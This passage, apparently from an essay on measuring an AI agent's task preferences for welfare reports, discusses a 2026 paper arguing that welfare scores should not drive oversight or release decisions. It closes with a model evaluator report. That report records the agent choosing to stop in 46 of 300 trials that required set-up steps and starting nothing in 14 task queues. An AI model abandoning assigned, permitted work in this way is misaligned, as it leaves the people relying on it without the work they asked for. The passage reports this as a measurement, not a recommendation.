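*AI Welfare Is Bullshit* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that welfare scores shouldn't determine decisions about oversight, release or accountability. This is persuasive for those decisions, where a mistaken score could weaken a safeguard, but less so for low-effort, reversible measures. If the order of the work doesn't matter, the company loses almost nothing by letting its agent do its metaphors first, even if the agent has no welfare to improve.

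A welfare report should therefore give the ranking at each price and state the theory that connects preference to welfare, without claiming that any one ranking is the agent's true preference. If the measures conflict and step 4 can't explain why, the report should say that the evidence doesn't favour either option.

### A model report

For the company, the evaluator can put the result in one paragraph:

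At the start of a conversation, under its usual system prompt and with its usual tools, the agent prefers writing metaphors to debugging when it can begin either immediately, but prefers debugging when each task first requires about 20 set-up steps. This was measured in a forced-choice test with matched tasks of about 300 words, in which the agent had to do the task it picked after 0 to 20 unit conversions. At 12 conversions, neither task had a clear lead. The agent refused none of the 600 choice trials, but chose to stop in 46 of the 300 that required conversions. The test correctly predicted the most common first task in a reserved queue, both with 20 set-up steps and without them (200 queues each). Its predictions for individual queues were wrong in 29% of those with set-up steps and 38% of those without, including 14 queues in which the agent started nothing. Separate ratings and breakpoints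 put debugging first, which was wrong for the queue without set-up steps. Sorting came last in every test. These results don't cover longer tasks, other system prompts or later versions of the model, and they don't measure how carefully the agent works.
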